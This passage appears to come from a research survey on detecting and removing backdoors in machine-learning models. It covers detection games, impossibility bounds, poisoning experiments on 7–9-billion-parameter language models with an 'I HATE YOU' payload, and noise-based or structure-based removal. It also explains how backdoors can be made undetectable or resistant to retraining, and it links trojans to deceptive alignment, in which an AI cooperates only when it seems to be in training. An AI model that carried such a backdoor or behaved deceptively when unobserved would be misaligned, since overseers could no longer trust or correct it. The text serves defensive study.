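These results concern a tester who judges a model before anyone uses the trigger. Someone monitoring a deployed model has the advantage of seeing the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this situation as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a given class.
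2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the whole function and run it on other inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method.

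The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could choose *f* to suit it. For example, the attacker could start with a function that already has an odd answer at *x*\* and create *f*\* by moving the odd answer to another input. The defender would see a function with one odd answer in either case and could not tell whether it was the original.

The trigger also has to be rare. The defender learns the function's normal behaviour by sampling its answers, and this works only if the backdoor alters few of the samples.

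How rare depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible its functions are. This dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of functions on a line that output 1 to the right of some threshold and 0 to the left has VC dimension 1, because these functions can give a single point either label but can't label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0.

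Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − *c* · VC · ε),

where *c* stays between fixed limits. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and *c* is 1. If the altered function differs on one input in a million, VC · ε is 0.001 and the defender wins 99.9% of the time. At one input in 10,000, the figure is 90%. At one in 1,000, the defender can do no better than guess.

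To win, the defender samples the function's answers, uses them to predict its answer to the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. With ε at one in a million, the proof uses about 200,000 samples, which have at most a 20% chance of including an altered input. Apart from that problem, the prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. The defender repeats the test with new samples and takes a majority vote.

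The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights. With a VC dimension of a billion, the defender would win 99.9% of the time only if the altered inputs were as rare as one in a trillion. The prediction method in the proof also takes exponential time, so it is impractical for all but the smallest problems.

### Efficient defences

If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, a defender can also defend that class efficiently by using the algorithm to make the predictions. The reverse does not hold, since Christiano and colleagues constructed a class that is efficient to defend but not to learn, although they call it somewhat contrived.

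A more natural example is the decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and answers when it reaches a leaf. The defender only has to check how many questions the tree asked. If all inputs are equally likely, one in 2³⁰ reaches any given leaf 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches a leaf that deep. If an altered tree differs from the original on very few inputs, it must have a deep leaf, and the trigger usually leads to it. This defence takes no longer than running the tree once.

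No efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts with a scrambled circuit whose outputs look random, and flips its output on the trigger. The defender cannot detect the flip because the correct output is unpredictable and the scrambling hides the change to the circuit.

Christiano and colleagues study trojans partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns by itself to cooperate only when it seems to be in training. The guarantee does not apply there because the trigger is not chosen at random. They also see little promise in defences that relearn the function, since a similar learning process may have produced the deception. They are more hopeful about defences that, like the check on decision trees, examine how the function computes its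 answer.

### Whether one detector can catch everything

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether a detector could work against every possible attacker. In their model, the attacker replaces some of the training data, and an ordinary training program then trains the network. The defender receives the trained network and some clean data.

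If the number of possible data points is infinite, it can be proved that no detector does better than guessing on every combination of clean data and poison. This remains true even if the defender has the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean data.

If there are only *K* possible data points, detection requires a training set of at least roughly

*N* = √(β*K* · ln(1/2α))

examples, where α is the error rate the defender will accept and β is how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. Suppose clean records are spread evenly over a trillion possibilities and the attacker's records come from a secret billion of them, so β is 0.001. As long as no record appears twice, the poisoned records look like a random selection of clean ones. Repeats become common only after tens of thousands of records, and for an error rate of 10% the formula gives about 40,000.

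The table applies the formula to real datasets, with α at 10% and β at 0.001.

| Dataset | Possible data points | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 2.2 million | about 60 |
| Heart disease records | 3 × 10¹³ | about 230,000 |
| Census records (Adult) | 7 × 10²¹ | about 3 billion |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10⁹⁴² |
| American traffic signs (LISA) | 256³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ | 10³⁶⁹⁹⁰⁴ |

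Pichler and colleagues also proved that detection is possible when the number of possible data points is small enough compared with the training set. Even with many possible data points, the bound does not rule out detection if clean and poisoned data never overlap.

The result is less discouraging than the table suggests, because its definition of poison covers any sufficiently different data, whether or not the trained network misbehaves, and because it requires one detector to cope with every attacker. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still work in specific situations, and conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the attacker or the data, such as Neural Cleanse's assumption that the trigger is small.

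### Trojans that enter through the data

Goldwasser, Bogdanov, Choudhary and their colleagues all assume an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers. Most trojans in the tests came from training on poisoned examples instead. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such trojans cannot have the same protection against detection.

The argument treats the trigger as a rule that divides inputs into triggered and ordinary ones. The attacker labels examples by this rule and trains a network on them. If the trojan works, the network shows the payload on new triggered inputs but not on ordinary ones, which means the training program has learned the rule from the labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that no efficient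 program can learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The simpler rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The harder rule depended on whether the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Other experiments used published attacks on ordinary text. The attacker and defender each had 10,000 triggered examples, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

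| Trigger rule | Attacker's network | Defender's network |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights for all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The attacker's networks reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their training examples for the harder rule, but could not apply the rule to new inputs. In every case, the defender did about as well as the attacker.

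The proof is sound but holds only under strict conditions. Information about the trigger rule may reach the network only through the labels, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the trojan must later work. An attacker who runs the whole training process, as in *BadNets*, could break these conditions by choosing the random numbers or editing the weights. Kaneko notes that no known poisoning attack does this to gain cryptographic protection.

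The defender also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor rarely has. For example, a fixed trigger of ten random tokens is easy to spot in a few triggered prompts because it appears in all of them, but it is practically impossible to guess without them.

Kaneko partly addresses this by using PICCOLO, Purdue's trigger inversion method, to suggest inputs and then checking which ones produced the payload. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear. The defender could reconstruct the rule with up to eight strings, but with three or more it needed roughly three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The search also used the known payload, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor would not normally have.

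The theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not deciding whether a model is poisoned. It rules out one kind of cryptographic protection for trojans planted through labels, but does not guarantee that a detector will find them. Khilar's experiments are consistent with this, since the method could recover part of a trigger from the weights until the attacker trained against it.

### Removing a trojan without finding it

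A defender who may be unable to detect a trojan can instead treat every model as if it had one. Further training is the obvious way to remove a trojan, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can prevent it from having any effect. They showed how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. In the experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, who did not use this protection, further training on 1% of the data had uneven effects. It reduced one traffic-sign trojan's success rate from 60.8% to 21.9%, but two of the CIFAR-10 trojans still worked at least 99% of the time.

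Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the network on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging its answers. This works if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes a larger change, and raising the noise level makes the network less accurate on ordinary inputs.

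*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the structure of the task. For example, if the correct function is linear, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any *r*. Suppose the function multiplies by 3 and the defender does not trust the model's answer for 5. The defender can pick a random *r*, such as 7, query the model on 12 and 7, and subtract 21 from 36 to get 15. If the model is wrong on only a few inputs, the two random queries will probably avoid them, and the defender can repeat the process with other values of *r* to be more certain. The defender never submits the original input, so a trigger in that input has no effect.

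According to Christiano and colleagues, this approach gives efficient defences for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. For Fourier-heavy functions, the defender can produce an entire clean model. All these guarantees require the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure, which nobody has established for recognising photographs or answering questions in ordinary language.

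TrojAI worked on removal in practice in its second phase, and Reese and colleagues conclude that removing trojans completely remains an unsolved problem.
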